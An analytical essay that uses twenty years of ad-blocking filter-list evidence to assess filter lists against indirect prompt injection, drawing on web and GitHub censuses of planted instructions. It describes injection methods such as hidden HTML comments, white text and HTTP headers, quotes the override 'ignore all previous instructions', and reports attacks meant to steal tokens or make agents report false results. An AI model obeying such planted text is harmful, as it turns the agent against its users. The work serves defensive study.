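# What ad blocking predicts about filter lists against indirect prompt injection

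## How filter lists work and what indirect prompt injection is

An ad blocker is a program, usually a browser extension, that keeps advertising and tracking code off the pages a person visits. Most ad blockers identify ads using a filter list, a shared and regularly updated set of rules that specifies which web content to block or remove. The most widely used list is EasyList. Rick Petnel started it in spring 2005 for an early extension called Adblock, according to EasyList's history page. Four authors now maintain it with help from users on its forum.

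An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads outside content and takes actions with tools, such as a browser or an email account. Some web pages now contain text meant to make a visiting agent do something its user never asked for, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. One proposed defense, similar to an ad blocker, is a list of known bad sites, phrases and page structures that software applies before the model reads the page. Ad blocking offers twenty years of evidence about what happens to such lists once the people whose content is blocked respond. How much of that evidence applies to prompt injection depends first on how similar the two kinds of filtering are.

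### What an ad blocker does while a page loads

When a browser opens a web page, it first fetches the page's HTML, the marked-up text that describes the page's contents. The HTML refers to other items, such as images, scripts, style sheets and frames that hold other pages. The browser requests each item separately, often from a company other than the one that runs the site. An ad blocker checks every request before it leaves the browser.

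It compares the requested address with the network rules on its list. A network rule stops a request to a matching address before the browser fetches anything. The pattern that turns up most often, according to Adblock Plus' *How to write filters*, a guide from the maker of one of the main blockers, looks like this:

`||example.com^`

The rule `||example.com^` blocks any request to example.com or its subdomains. The two bars fix the match to the beginning of the domain name. The caret matches a separator, which is either the end of the address or any character that could not belong to a name, such as a slash or a colon. A dot is not a separator, so the rule does not block the unrelated site example.com.ar. Authors can narrow a rule by adding options after a dollar sign. With `$script`, the rule applies only to scripts, and with `$third-party`, it applies only to requests to a domain other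 than the page's own.

When a network rule matches, the blocker also looks for an exception rule, which allows content that another rule would block:

`@@||example.com/ads/banner.gif`

This rule lets one banner through, even if other rules match it. Exceptions are mostly used to correct rules that block too much. In the guide's example, a user writes the rule `adv` to block advertising, but it also blocks a page called advice.html, so the user adds the exception `@@advice` to unblock it. Other pages break because their own code expects a script that has been blocked. For those, a rule can substitute an empty file of the right type.

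Some ads involve no separate request. They sit in the page's own HTML next to the article, and the blocker deals with them once the browser has that HTML and is building the page. An element-hiding rule hides a matching part of a page that the browser has already fetched:

`example.com##.ad-banner`

This rule hides every element of the class "ad-banner" on example.com. A class is a label that developers attach to parts of a page, usually for styling. If the rule's author leaves out the domain, the rule applies on every site, and other sites may use the same label for something legitimate.

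Hiding an element does less than blocking it, because browsers generally still fetch hidden elements. As Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018) point out in *Who Filters the Filters*, element-hiding rules therefore tidy the page without saving data or protecting privacy. These rules still made up 44 percent of the roughly 71,000 rules they counted in EasyList, while 47 percent were network rules and 9 percent were exceptions.

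### How rules reach the browser

Few users write rules themselves. Installing a blocker subscribes them to a default set of lists. Adblock Plus subscribes them to EasyList, to a list against sites that try to get round the blocker, and to a list of ads that the company considers acceptable. uBlock Origin, another popular blocker, uses an extended version of EasyList's syntax and starts with EasyList, its sister list EasyPrivacy, a list of malicious addresses and several others. Anyone can subscribe to more lists. Other users write almost all of the ready-made lists and publish them under open-source licenses, according to Adblock Plus' *What are filter lists?*

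An ad blocker subscribes to a filter list by repeatedly downloading a text file. The list's maintainers set the interval in a comment at the top of the file, such as `! Expires: 5 days`. EasyList used five days when Wladimir Palant (2010), in *Downloading a file regularly*, described that interval as a compromise between delivering updates quickly and not overloading the servers. Blockers have since shortened the wait. Raymond Hill, in *Ressenyes sobre uBlock Origin* (the Catalan page of user reviews for his extension), says that uBlock Origin now downloads only the differences between versions, so new rules arrive several times a day instead of once every six days.

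The interval also varies by device. AdBlock, a separate product despite its name, updates its lists on Samsung's mobile browser every 24 hours over Wi-Fi and every three days over a cellular connection. Its Safari users may go months without an update, because the lists refresh only when they open the app. In Chrome, the browser applies the rules that an extension declares. Rules packaged with the extension change only when the extension is updated, but Chrome for Developers' *Content filtering* also describes rules that an extension can change between updates.

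When a user reports a missed ad or a broken page, a list author changes a line and every subscriber gets the correction. Subscribers therefore have to trust whoever edits the list. Adblock Plus accepts its most powerful rules, which run small pieces of code inside the page, only from the user or from one list that it vets.

### How an agent reads a page

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare two washing machines. The agent's model receives the user's request along with the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. It then produces a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and its settings, such as "fetch this page". Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the context, the running text from which the model works. The model reads the longer context and produces the next call, and the loop repeats until the task is done. *The Landscape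 of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), classifies the system prompt and the user's request as trusted input and the tool results as untrusted. But all of it goes into one context, with only textual markers separating the parts.

What the model receives of a page depends on the software around it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, distinguish four common forms:

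- plain text, with all the markup stripped out
- the HTML, including comments and scripts
- the raw response from the server, which adds the technical headers that a browser never displays
- a snapshot of the page's structure after the browser has rendered it

Any filter can detect hidden text more easily in a page's HTML than in the plain text extracted from it. A person can't see a sentence in white letters on a white background, but its styling in the HTML shows that it is hidden. Converting the page to plain text removes that styling, so the sentence looks the same as the text around it.

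Older systems also mixed commands with other content. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as the voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts how a new standard in the 1980s fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Similarly, text typed into a web form could run as a database command, which programmers can now prevent by passing the text to the database separately from the command. Language models have no equivalent fix. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that they may never get one, because a model only predicts the next token (the next small piece of text) from everything before it. Developers can mark a passage as data and train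 the model to give instructions inside it less weight, but neither measure guarantees that the model will ignore those instructions.

### What makes an instruction an injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could also steer an application they had no access to, by planting instructions in material that a model would later retrieve. One target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser and followed instructions there even when the user could not see them. The paper also describes injections that arrive by email, hide in text a user copies and pastes, or consist of a short instruction to fetch a longer one from somewhere else.

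An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in content that an agent reads, meant to make the agent act for the author of that content. In a standard example from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a recruiter asks a model to summarize a candidate's strengths and weaknesses. The candidate's CV includes a line telling the model to ignore all previous instructions and call this candidate the best fit for the position. Products have shipped with this weakness. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* reported that Perplexity's Comet browser passed page text to its model without separating it from the user's request, so text on one page could give an attacker access to the user's email in another tab.

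The CV line is an attack because the person who wrote it had no authority over the agent. If the recruiter had typed the same sentence, it would have been an odd but legitimate request. A network rule can largely avoid this question because it goes by the address an item comes from. An injection filter, meaning any rule or detector that removes or flags injected instructions before the agent's model reads them, has to rely on some other feature that tends to accompany an injection.

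### The forms an injection filter can take

The simplest candidate is a blocklist of addresses. Like an ad blocker's network rule, it stops the agent from loading pages from sites known to carry injections. Eric Lawrence works on Microsoft's SmartScreen, which blocks known phishing and malware sites for human users. In *AI Injection Attacks*, a September 2025 post on his blog text/plain, he writes that agents should have the same protection but calls it "wildly insufficient". New bad sites appear by the second, and he doubts that anyone would recognize a site as a source of injections today. Allowing only reputable sites does not solve the problem, because they are full of comments, ads and excerpts that other people wrote.

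Ads and indirect prompt injections differ in where the unwanted content comes from. A rule against an ad server works well because the ad and the article come from different addresses, so the browser can block one and still load the other. A malicious product review comes from the same address as the product page, so blocking that address would block the whole page.

A phrase list matches text by its wording. Ad blockers do this in a limited way with rules that select part of a page by its text. For example, `example.com#?#.sidebar > span:has-text(Advertisement)` hides a label in the sidebar of one site if it contains the word "Advertisement". An injection filter would look for "ignore previous instructions" and similar phrases. Ads are easier to match this way because advertisers often have to label them, while attackers don't have to use stock phrases. David C tells developers to be wary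 of this approach because an attack can be reworded in endless ways.

Another option is to delete the parts of a page that a human visitor would not see, such as HTML comments, text one pixel high, or text the same color as its background. An ad blocker's element-hiding rule only needs to keep visible content from being displayed to a person. The injection filter has to delete content because a hidden element normally stays in the HTML, where an agent can still read it. Such a rule needs no knowledge of the attacker's wording, which is a considerable advantage over a phrase list. However, it misses injections in plain view, and it may remove things that pages hide for ordinary reasons, such as collapsed menus.

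The remaining form is a detector, a model trained on examples to recognize injections. Its counterpart in ad blocking is a classifier that learns to recognize ads without hand-written rules. Some detectors are full-sized language models, and others are small models that run faster and cost less. DataFilter, built by Wang, Chen and their co-authors, takes the user's request and the untrusted text and returns the text with suspected injections removed. It needs the request because innocent text often contains commands. A filter that deleted every command would remove most of an email listing to-do items.

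Any of these filters can act on a whole page or on a fragment of it. Ad-blocking rules mostly remove a single script or box. Defenses against injection tend to be coarser. Of the 41 that Wang and colleagues surveyed, only 6 worked at the level of a text segment or smaller.

### Errors, coverage and delay

A filter makes a false positive when it removes something the user wanted, as the rule `adv` did with the advice page. It makes a false negative when it lets an unwanted item through.

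The study by Khodayari and colleagues suggests how often a phrase list could produce false positives. To find injections on the live web, they compiled 3,963 phrases and searched about 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with a smaller set of results from two services that scan internet servers. Of the 31,206 matches, review confirmed 15,387 as real injections, just under half. The share was lower in the archive alone, which is closer to what an agent would meet in ordinary browsing, at 12,075 of 27,860 matches, or 43 percent. Many of the false matches came from tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers could sort these out by hand afterwards, but an agent's filter has to decide before the model reads the page.

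Coverage is the share of encountered unwanted items that the filter removes. If an agent encounters 100 injections and the filter removes 90, coverage is 90 percent. Each encounter counts separately, so one injection on a busy page can affect coverage more than hundreds on pages that no agent visits. Coverage is harder to measure than false positives. The phrase search cannot be used to measure it, because the search could only find injections that used at least one of the 3,963 phrases.

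Repair delay is the time between a missed item's first appearance and the arrival of a working rule on users' machines. Someone has to notice the miss, someone has to write and check a rule, and users' software has to download it. Only the download depends on the subscription system. With a five-day update interval, a finished rule takes two and a half days on average to reach a subscriber.

Delay in adding rules limits a filter list's coverage. If an injection's wording stays in use for *L* days, agents encounter it at a steady rate, and the list takes *D* days to add a rule for it, then coverage for that wording is only 1 − *D*/*L*, even if the rule catches every copy from then on. For a wording that lasts ten days and a delay of five, coverage is 50 percent. If the attacker rewrites the text every five days and the old rules don't match the new versions, coverage falls to zero, even though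 the list eventually has a rule that matches every copy of each wording.

A single measurement of coverage is therefore weak evidence of how well a list will work against people who respond to it. A list keeps pace if its coverage holds up as they adapt and the burdens it creates are ones someone is willing to bear. The second condition is necessary because a filter could achieve perfect coverage by removing every page, but nobody would use it. A more useful filter takes volunteers' hours and computing time, and it removes some wanted content by mistake. Different people bear each of these burdens.

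## How few rules in an ad-blocking list do most of the work

EasyList contains tens of thousands of rules, but a few hundred of them do most of the blocking on ordinary pages. Snyder and colleagues showed this by studying nine years of edits in the list's public repository, then checking which rules matched anything on 10,000 websites over 74 days in 2018.

### Nine years of additions

Over the nine years, the maintainers added 124,615 rules and removed 52,146, a net gain of 72,469. Half of the rules they removed had been on the list for more than 3.8 years. The list grew fairly steadily, apart from a jump in 2013 when it absorbed Fanboy's List, another popular list.

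Old rules build up because nobody notices when they stop working. A user who sees an ad can ask for a rule against it, but when an advertising company closes or renames its server, the old rule stops matching. The researchers expected this before they measured it. In Brave's *The Mounting Cost of Stale Ad Blocking Rules*, a 2018 post about a one-day pilot for the study, they reasoned that the benefit of a new rule is easier to measure than the loss from deleting an old one.

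The list has grown more slowly since then. It had 71,217 rules in February 2019 and about 69,000 in May 2020, according to a talk by Snyder and colleagues. *Understanding Regional Filter Lists* (Böttger, Demir and colleagues, 2025) recorded 74,564 in May 2024. The list gained about 3,300 rules over those five years, whereas it had previously gained about 8,000 per year.

### Which rules matched anything

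For the 2018 test, Snyder and his co-authors took the 5,000 most popular sites in the Alexa ranking and a random 5,000 from the rest of the top million. Every day an automated browser opened each site's front page and up to three pages linked from it, about 30,000 pages in all. The browser recorded every request without blocking any. The researchers then compared the recorded addresses with that day's EasyList to see which rules would have applied.

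Of the network and exception rules, 90.16 percent never matched a request, 5.14 percent matched at least once on an average day, and 1.83 percent matched more than 1,000 times over the whole period. In the pilot, which covered about 30,000 pages, 201 rules accounted for 90 percent of the blocking.

One of the busiest rules was eight years old:

`.com/ads/$image,object,subdocument`

One rule blocks images, plug-in content and frames whose address contains ".com/ads/", which usually means a folder called "ads" at the top level of a .com site. The rule doesn't include any company's name. It matched 748,330 times during the study, or about 10,000 times a day.

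New rules were used much less than old ones. The maintainers added 2,202 network and exception rules during the 74 days, about 30 a day. A new rule was almost as likely as an old one to match at least once (9.45 percent against 9.84 percent). But among the rules that matched, new ones were used 0.65 times a day on average, against 6.14 times for old ones. Snyder and colleagues suggest that the list may already block the most troublesome items. The study doesn't show whether the maintainers could stop adding rules, because the researchers didn't freeze a copy of the list and measure how quickly its coverage fell.

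The 90 percent figure also overstates how much of the list is useless. A site outside the top 5,000 had only about a 1 in 200 chance of being sampled, so a rule written for one small site usually had nothing to match. All the visits came from Amazon servers in one region of the United States, and the browser never logged in. Some rules may apply only to ads that appear in other countries, behind a login or deeper within a site. A wider crawl would probably trigger many of the unused rules, but most of them only rarely, so a small number of rules would still do most of the blocking.

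### Longer lists that block less

EasyList is meant for English-language and international sites, and volunteers keep separate lists for other countries and languages. In a wider crawl, Böttger and colleagues visited popular sites from nine locations around the world and tested EasyList and eight regional lists on the 207 million requests they collected. They first removed any rules the regional lists shared with EasyList, to isolate what each one contributed.

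They found no statistically significant relationship between the number of rules in a list and the number of requests it blocked. Five of the nine lists show how far apart the two can be:

| List | Rules | Average share of a page's requests matched | Share of rules that matched at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyList | 74,564 | 13% | 6% |
| Japan | 5,633 | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Germany | 5,532 | 5.1% | 4.8% |
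| France | 20,393 | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| China | 18,997 | under 1.3% | 2.8% |

A list's length didn't predict how much it blocked, and neither did its number of edits or contributors. The Japanese list matched more than EasyList with less than a tenth of the rules. The French list was almost four times as long as the German one but matched half as much.

With only nine lists, a statistical test would detect only a strong relationship, so a weak one could still exist. The researchers also counted blocked requests without checking whether each one was an ad or a tracker. One rule in the Chinese list was meant to block GIF images on two sites, but in their test it matched requests to more than 17,000 domains, including Samsung's. A badly written rule can make a list look more effective than it is, and the Japanese list's lead could come partly from rules that are too broad.

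Matches were still concentrated in a small share of the rules, as Snyder and his co-authors had found in 2018. Across all nine lists, about 93 percent of the rules matched nothing. The 100 rules that matched most often covered 80 percent of the matched requests, and the top 1,000 covered 99 percent.

### Why a few rules are enough

Most sites that carry advertising get their ads by adding code from an advertising company, which supplies thousands of other sites in the same way. A single rule against that company's domain therefore blocks its ads on all of them.

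Tracking, which supports much of this advertising, is similarly concentrated. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on web tracking, describes third-party cookie tracking as widespread but dominated by a few companies. *From Third-Party to First-Party* (Böttger, Khouja and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author as the regional one, grouped near-identical tracking scripts from a crawl of about 25,000 sites. The ten largest groups appeared on 74 percent of sites, and eight of them belonged to Google.

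These companies also have reasons to keep their addresses stable. Customers have written the addresses into their own pages, so a change would stop the ads from loading until each customer updated its code. Browsers also store files by address to avoid downloading them twice, so a company that keeps changing its address has to deliver the same file again and pay for the extra traffic. Snyder and colleagues give both as reasons to expect most advertisers to keep their addresses. Some did move during the 74 days, but the researchers saw no general shift away from listed addresses.

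A rule can keep working after a tracker's address changes if sites keep the same path. Some sites now receive Google Analytics data at their own address and forward it to Google, so a rule against Google's domain no longer catches it. *SST-Guard* (2026) identified 40,199 such requests on 6,314 domains. EasyPrivacy, a filter list for blocking trackers, still matched 93.5 percent of them. About 72 percent of the domains had kept Google's default path, `/g/collect`, and a general rule against that path works on any site that uses it.

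Concentration helps much less without such habits. In the crawl dominated by Google, Böttger and colleagues collected the addresses of scripts that used tracking cookies belonging to the visited site. EasyList and EasyPrivacy together would have blocked only 27.5 percent of those addresses. This figure is a share of distinct addresses, while the Google Analytics figure is a share of requests. Still, the comparison suggests that having few suppliers is not enough, and that the rules also need something that stays the same from one site to the next.

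### What unused rules cost

An unused rule still takes up computing time on every subscriber's device, and uBlock Origin alone has almost 10.9 million users on Firefox. The browser has to hold each request until the blocker has checked it, because blocking a file after it has downloaded would save nothing. In the pilot, Brave took 51.2 seconds to check 200,000 addresses against all the network and exception rules, and 8 seconds with only the rules that had matched something.

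The problem was worse on iPhones. An iPhone blocker passes its rules to the system, which converts them into a faster format whenever they change. In tests by Snyder and colleagues, converting 1,000 rules took 0.24 seconds on an iPhone X. Converting 40,000 took 7.4 seconds on the same phone and 11.6 seconds on the older iPhone 6s. At the time, the system also rejected lists of more than 50,000 rules, and EasyList's network and exception rules took up most of that limit. People who browse in languages other than English were the worst off, because they also needed a regional list.

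For iPhones, the researchers proposed shipping only the rules likely to be useful. For desktop browsers, where a blocker can run its own code, they proposed matching in two stages:

1. Before a request goes out, the blocker checks it against a short list of commonly used rules, 3,259 in their test.
2. If none of them matches, the browser sends the request, and the blocker checks the remaining 36,000 or so rules in the background. A rule that matches at this stage moves to the short list, so it will block the next such request in time.

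They built this into Adblock Plus and ran it on the same 10,000 sites. It cut the time that requests spent waiting by 62.5 percent and kept over 99 percent of the blocking. Only 138 requests that the full list would have stopped got through, and 186 rules moved to the short list. The browser contacted third parties about 5 percent more often than with the full list, but part of that may be ordinary variation between crawls, since total requests also rose by 3 percent.

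This design accepts that each rare item will get through once, which is reasonable for ads because one extra banner does little harm. The researchers gave every blocked item equal importance and assumed that other tools would handle serious security threats. An agent's filter could not put off any checks this way, but a model often takes seconds to process a page, so a little extra time for text matching would hardly matter.

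For a list of phrases, the bigger problem with old rules would be false positives. A rule against an abandoned ad server usually matches nothing, but tutorials and news articles can go on quoting a phrase after attackers stop using it. The filter would then keep removing legitimate text without blocking any attacks.

### What another list would need

A short list can cover most of the unwanted content if it comes from a few sources, or from many people using the same few tools, and if whoever produces it would lose something by changing their habits. Scattered sources each need a separate rule, and a rule soon stops working if its target can change without losing anything.

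Lists of malicious sites show what scattered sources might look like. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared three free lists of dangerous domains with a week of real lookups, the requests that computers make to find a site's numerical address. Of the names that matched, one pair of lists shared 27, another pair shared 3, and the remaining pair shared none. The threats may be spread over a great many domains, each found by only some list authors, or the three lists may cover different kinds of threat.

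Injected instructions could meet the first part of the condition if many attackers reused the same wording, or template, with only small changes. The second part looks harder to meet, because an attacker who rewords a sentence doesn't break a customer's page or pay to deliver a file again. Still, people often keep a default they could easily change, as most of the Google Analytics sites did with `/g/collect`. Attackers who copy a template may do the same until a filter gives them a reason to rewrite it.

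Snyder and his co-authors also left element-hiding rules, nearly half of EasyList, out of their study, partly because the elements on a page change as people use it. El Hajj Chehade, Siby and Troncoso (2024) explain in *SINBAD* that these rules are also hard to test from recorded requests, since they act only on a page that is open in a browser. They traced 32 percent of the broken-page reports in their EasyList data to rules that change page content, so such rules do affect live sites, but the reports don't show whether a few of them account for most of the effect. The evidence that a few rules do most of the blocking therefore comes from network rules, while a filter that looks for phrases or hidden text inside a page is more like an element-hiding rule.

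## What a filter list could match in the injections found so far

Two studies from 2026 counted the instructions that people have published for AI agents to find. On the open web, a few wordings accounted for most of the injections. On GitHub, attacks were very rare, and attackers had tailored some of them to one project's agent.

### Injections on the open web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. Of the 15,387 injections they confirmed, 12,075 came from that snapshot, where they appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

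Most people who wrote the injections ran the sites that carried them. In the Common Crawl sample, 81 percent of the injections were in the site's own content and 18 percent were in material other people had placed there, such as job ads. Fewer than 2 percent were in user comments.

Few of the injections tried to steal anything. The researchers labeled each one by its purpose, using more than one label where several applied:

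| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, mostly by asking for random or endless output | 8,894 |
| Forbidding the reuse of personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Exposing bots, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word | 3,096 |
| Replacing the model's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 |

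Site owners wrote much of this text to protest against programs that collect web pages in bulk, and a filter list's maintainers would have to decide whether to block it.

The researchers also measured how often injection authors reused wording. They replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders, then grouped texts whose main words overlapped by more than 75 percent, which produced 363 templates. The most common template accounted for 3,504 injections, and the top 54 accounted for 95 percent of the total. Another 144 templates appeared only once. Ad blocking shows a similar pattern, in which a small share of the rules accounts for most of the blocking.

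Models rarely obeyed these injections. The researchers picked 100 of them, each worded differently, and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in the four formats described earlier, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials (1.6 percent).

The models followed the injected instructions most often when the input was plain text, in 3.9 percent of trials overall and 8 percent for the small models. With HTML the overall rate was 1.1 percent, probably because the markup shows that the text is hidden. With the raw server response it was 0.2 percent, but about a quarter of those trials failed because the input was too long for the model. The models had no tools in any of the trials, so the results don't show how often an agent would take a harmful action.

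### Attacks on GitHub

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue to report a bug or request a feature, or a pull request to propose a change to the code. Many projects now use agents to sort issues and review changes. Some of these agents can run commands or use the project's access tokens, which work like passwords. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments in issues, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them.

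Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. These included every public issue and pull request that people created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest came from an archive that covers only part of the site.

The researchers looked for hidden text instead of particular phrases. Their software extracted HTML comments and discarded routine markers added by other programs, leaving 4.9 million items. Language models then picked out text that seemed to address an AI. The researchers removed anything that GitHub had copied from a project's standard forms and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand, because the models' labels were often wrong.

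The final set had 2,281 texts meant for AI agents. Only 43 were attacks, or one attack for every 3.3 million items. Projects had written 1,519 of the others to coordinate their own agents, for instance to mark a task as taken. Another 374 steered what an AI wrote, such as the language of its code reviews, and 345 were restrictions on agents or requests that they identify themselves.

The researchers counted a text as an attack if it was written to turn someone else's agent against that person's interests. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were meant to steal secrets such as access tokens. Sixteen were meant to use the agent for a side job, such as promoting the attacker's own projects, and eight were meant to make it report a false result, for example that an issue had already passed review.

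More than half of the attacks (24) targeted a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields. The attackers could have found those names in the project's public configuration. A rule that matched the names would be of little use to other projects. A list might do better by matching the wording around them, since several of the published examples imitate an official update or override.

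### Phrases

The 43 percent share of real injections among the Common Crawl matches is higher than an agent would encounter in ordinary browsing. Khodayari and colleagues counted every match in an HTTP header as real, but an agent sees headers only if its software passes on the raw response. Headers contained 5,408 of the 12,075 real injections. Excluding header matches leaves 6,667 real injections among 22,452 matches, or about 30 percent.

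Phrase matching did much worse on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo compiled 3,721 phrases in a similar way and searched one month of issues, pull requests and comments. They set aside the output of AI review tools and anything written by a repository's owner (a repository is a project's collection of code and discussion). Of the 123 matches left, 116 were false:

- 53 were ordinary English, such as "new instructions"
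- 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack
- 12 were tests of software meant to detect injections
- the rest were mostly notices against AI, checklists and games

That leaves seven real matches, or 6 percent. The two studies' results differ partly because of which text they included. Site owners wrote most of the real injections on the web, while the GitHub test excluded anything written by repository owners.

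*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detection methods, describes phrase rules as highly precise on known attack wording. The two censuses suggest that this precision depends on whether people other than attackers use the same words. Programmers often discuss prompt injection, so a rule that works well on a shopping site could produce many false positives on GitHub.

Phrase rules also miss reworded attacks, and some hidden text contains no instruction to match. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) presents six examples based on real resumes. Only two tell the model what to do. The other four hide a list of skills, a description of past work, a copy of the job requirements and a professional certificate. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), false qualifications can work more reliably than instructions, because many screening systems sort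 a resume into fields before scoring it. A phrase rule could not remove these claims without also removing them from honest resumes.

### Addresses

The injections found in Common Crawl were on only 285 hosts (named servers such as www.example.com), so a list of 285 addresses would have covered them all. But on 25 of those hosts, the injections were in material from outside contributors, such as job ads and marketplace listings. Blocking these hosts would cut an agent off from whole job boards because of a few advertisers.

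The length of an address list also depends on how many hosts each template appears on. One template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, so two address rules would cover it. Another appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts, so an address list would need 1,018 rules to cover it, while a phrase list might need only one.

The second template was probably a server setting that people had copied. Its figures almost match those for a header called X-LLM, which carried 1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts. At least 733 of the template's hosts were not among those in Common Crawl, so an agent following ordinary links would probably seldom reach them. An agent that did reach one would see the text only if its software passed on the headers. A rule against this template would match a large share of the known hosts but might prevent very little.

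Address rules are even less useful on GitHub. The 43 attacks were spread over 32 repositories, and 19 of the attacks targeted projects run by six large companies, including Microsoft and Google. A project's own agent has to read the issues people file in its repository, so it can't block that address.

A list of bad accounts would not help much either. One account posted 11 of the attacks, but most accounts were well established, and those that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years. Nakibly and Babo recommend a rule based on the author's relationship to the project, which GitHub records. The filter would remove hidden text unless a project member wrote it.

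Such a rule would have caught most of the attacks, since 29 of the 43 came from accounts with no link to the project. Another 13 came from the repository owner's account, including the 11 by the single account, which were bait for other people's agents. The author of the remaining attack had since deleted their account. Most websites don't publish a comparable record of who wrote each part of a page.

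### Hidden text

The simplest rule against hidden text deletes HTML comments. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* lists this rule among the protections for GitHub's coding agent.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models. Each model acted as the targeted agent, with mock tools that recorded its requests without carrying them out. Four models never followed the injected instructions. The fifth, OpenAI's small gpt-5.6-luna, followed them fully or partly in 8 of the 43 attacks (19 percent). Seven of those 8 targeted agents that sort new issues, a job that suits a small, fast model. After the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model followed any injected instructions.

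The design of the test guaranteed that result. The researchers had searched only HTML comments in issues and pull requests, so removing comments removed every attack. They also counted a model as obeying only if it did not take the same action without the comments. The replay therefore doesn't show how well the rule would work against attackers who put their instructions elsewhere.

In the replay, stripping comments also reduced the number of items that went unanswered. Claude Opus 5.5 never obeyed an attack, but it returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, which left the legitimate task undone. Without the comments, that number fell to 6. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it fell from 16 to 4.

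The researchers had some reason to concentrate on comments. When they checked two million READMEs, the introductory pages of projects, for comments and three other ways of hiding text, 105 of the 107 repositories with text aimed at AI had put it in comments. GitHub removes the styling that could hide text in other ways, so comments are the easiest way to hide it there. But only four of the 107 contained attacks, so this is weak evidence of what attackers would do if comments stopped working.

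Stripping comments would also have removed 2,238 other texts meant for agents, or 52 for every attack. Many of these were notes that projects relied on to keep their own agents from duplicating work.

On the web, comments are a much less common hiding place:

| Where the injection was | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Elements of the page, visible or hidden by styling | 4,608 | 30% |
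| Structured data, mostly written for search engines | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata, such as link previews | 221 | 1% |

About 70 percent of the injections were in parts of the response that browsers never display, but a rule that deletes comments would have removed only 4 percent. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) scanned 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites that send headers aimed at AI agents, with only 30 injection attempts among them. Deleting every such header would therefore remove far more harmless messages than attacks, but most agents, such as those asked to summarize a page, seldom need these headers.

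Converting a page to plain text removes instructions hidden in some of these places, but not those hidden by styling. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) built a fake council page about garbage collection and planted six instructions in it. The conversion dropped the one in a comment and the one in an image description. The other four reached the model, including white text on a white background and text in an element one pixel wide. This was one person's test of one page.

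A more thorough filter would open the page in a browser and keep only what a person could see. The web census suggests this would catch most injections in the page's elements. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited those pages in January 2026, they could still find and examine 2,939 of the 4,608 injections, and styling hid 2,703 of those, or 92 percent.

This filter would have to check for more than the standard settings that tell a browser not to show something, because only 281 of the injections used them. More injections hid text by using colors with too little contrast (2,397), covering it with another element (1,860) or placing it outside the visible area (1,802), and many combined several methods. To detect these, the filter has to work out how the finished page looks.

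The filter would also delete some legitimate text. The researchers treated text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. Many legitimate pages use pale gray captions with contrast below that ratio. Neither study measured how much legitimate text a visibility rule would remove.

A filter could combine the two signals and remove a suspicious phrase only where it is hidden. A tutorial that quotes an attack normally shows the quotation to its readers, so the filter would leave it in place. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, 2026), a report from the security company Forcepoint, recommends checking for concealment for this reason. The combined rule should produce fewer false positives than a phrase list, but it would miss visible attacks and reworded ones.

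### What the searches could not find

Khodayari and colleagues found injections by searching for certain phrases, so the figure of 54 templates for 95 percent of injections describes only the injections that such a search could find. Suppose a share *m* of all injections on the web contains at least one of those phrases. Rules for the 54 templates would then cover 0.95 × *m* of the total, which is 86 percent if *m* is 90 percent but only 29 percent if *m* is 30 percent.

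Nobody knows what *m* is. To estimate it, researchers would need a sample of injections found without searching for phrases. If injections are about as rare as the census suggests, researchers would have to check about 12 million random pages to find 100. The same problem affects the finding that 99 percent of the injections told the model to abandon its task, since many of the search phrases were versions of that command.

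Nakibly and Babo avoided this bias by looking for hidden text, but their method excluded visible attacks. Khodayari and his co-authors describe their count as a lower bound, and the GitHub count is also a lower bound.

Security companies ran their own searches in 2026, and most of them also started from phrases. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search of several Common Crawl snapshots, each with two to three billion pages. Google's researchers looked for common phrases, used a Gemini model to assess the context, and checked the results by hand. They found mostly pranks, attempts at promotion and notices to keep AI away, with few serious attacks. Malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the increase could be from a very small base.

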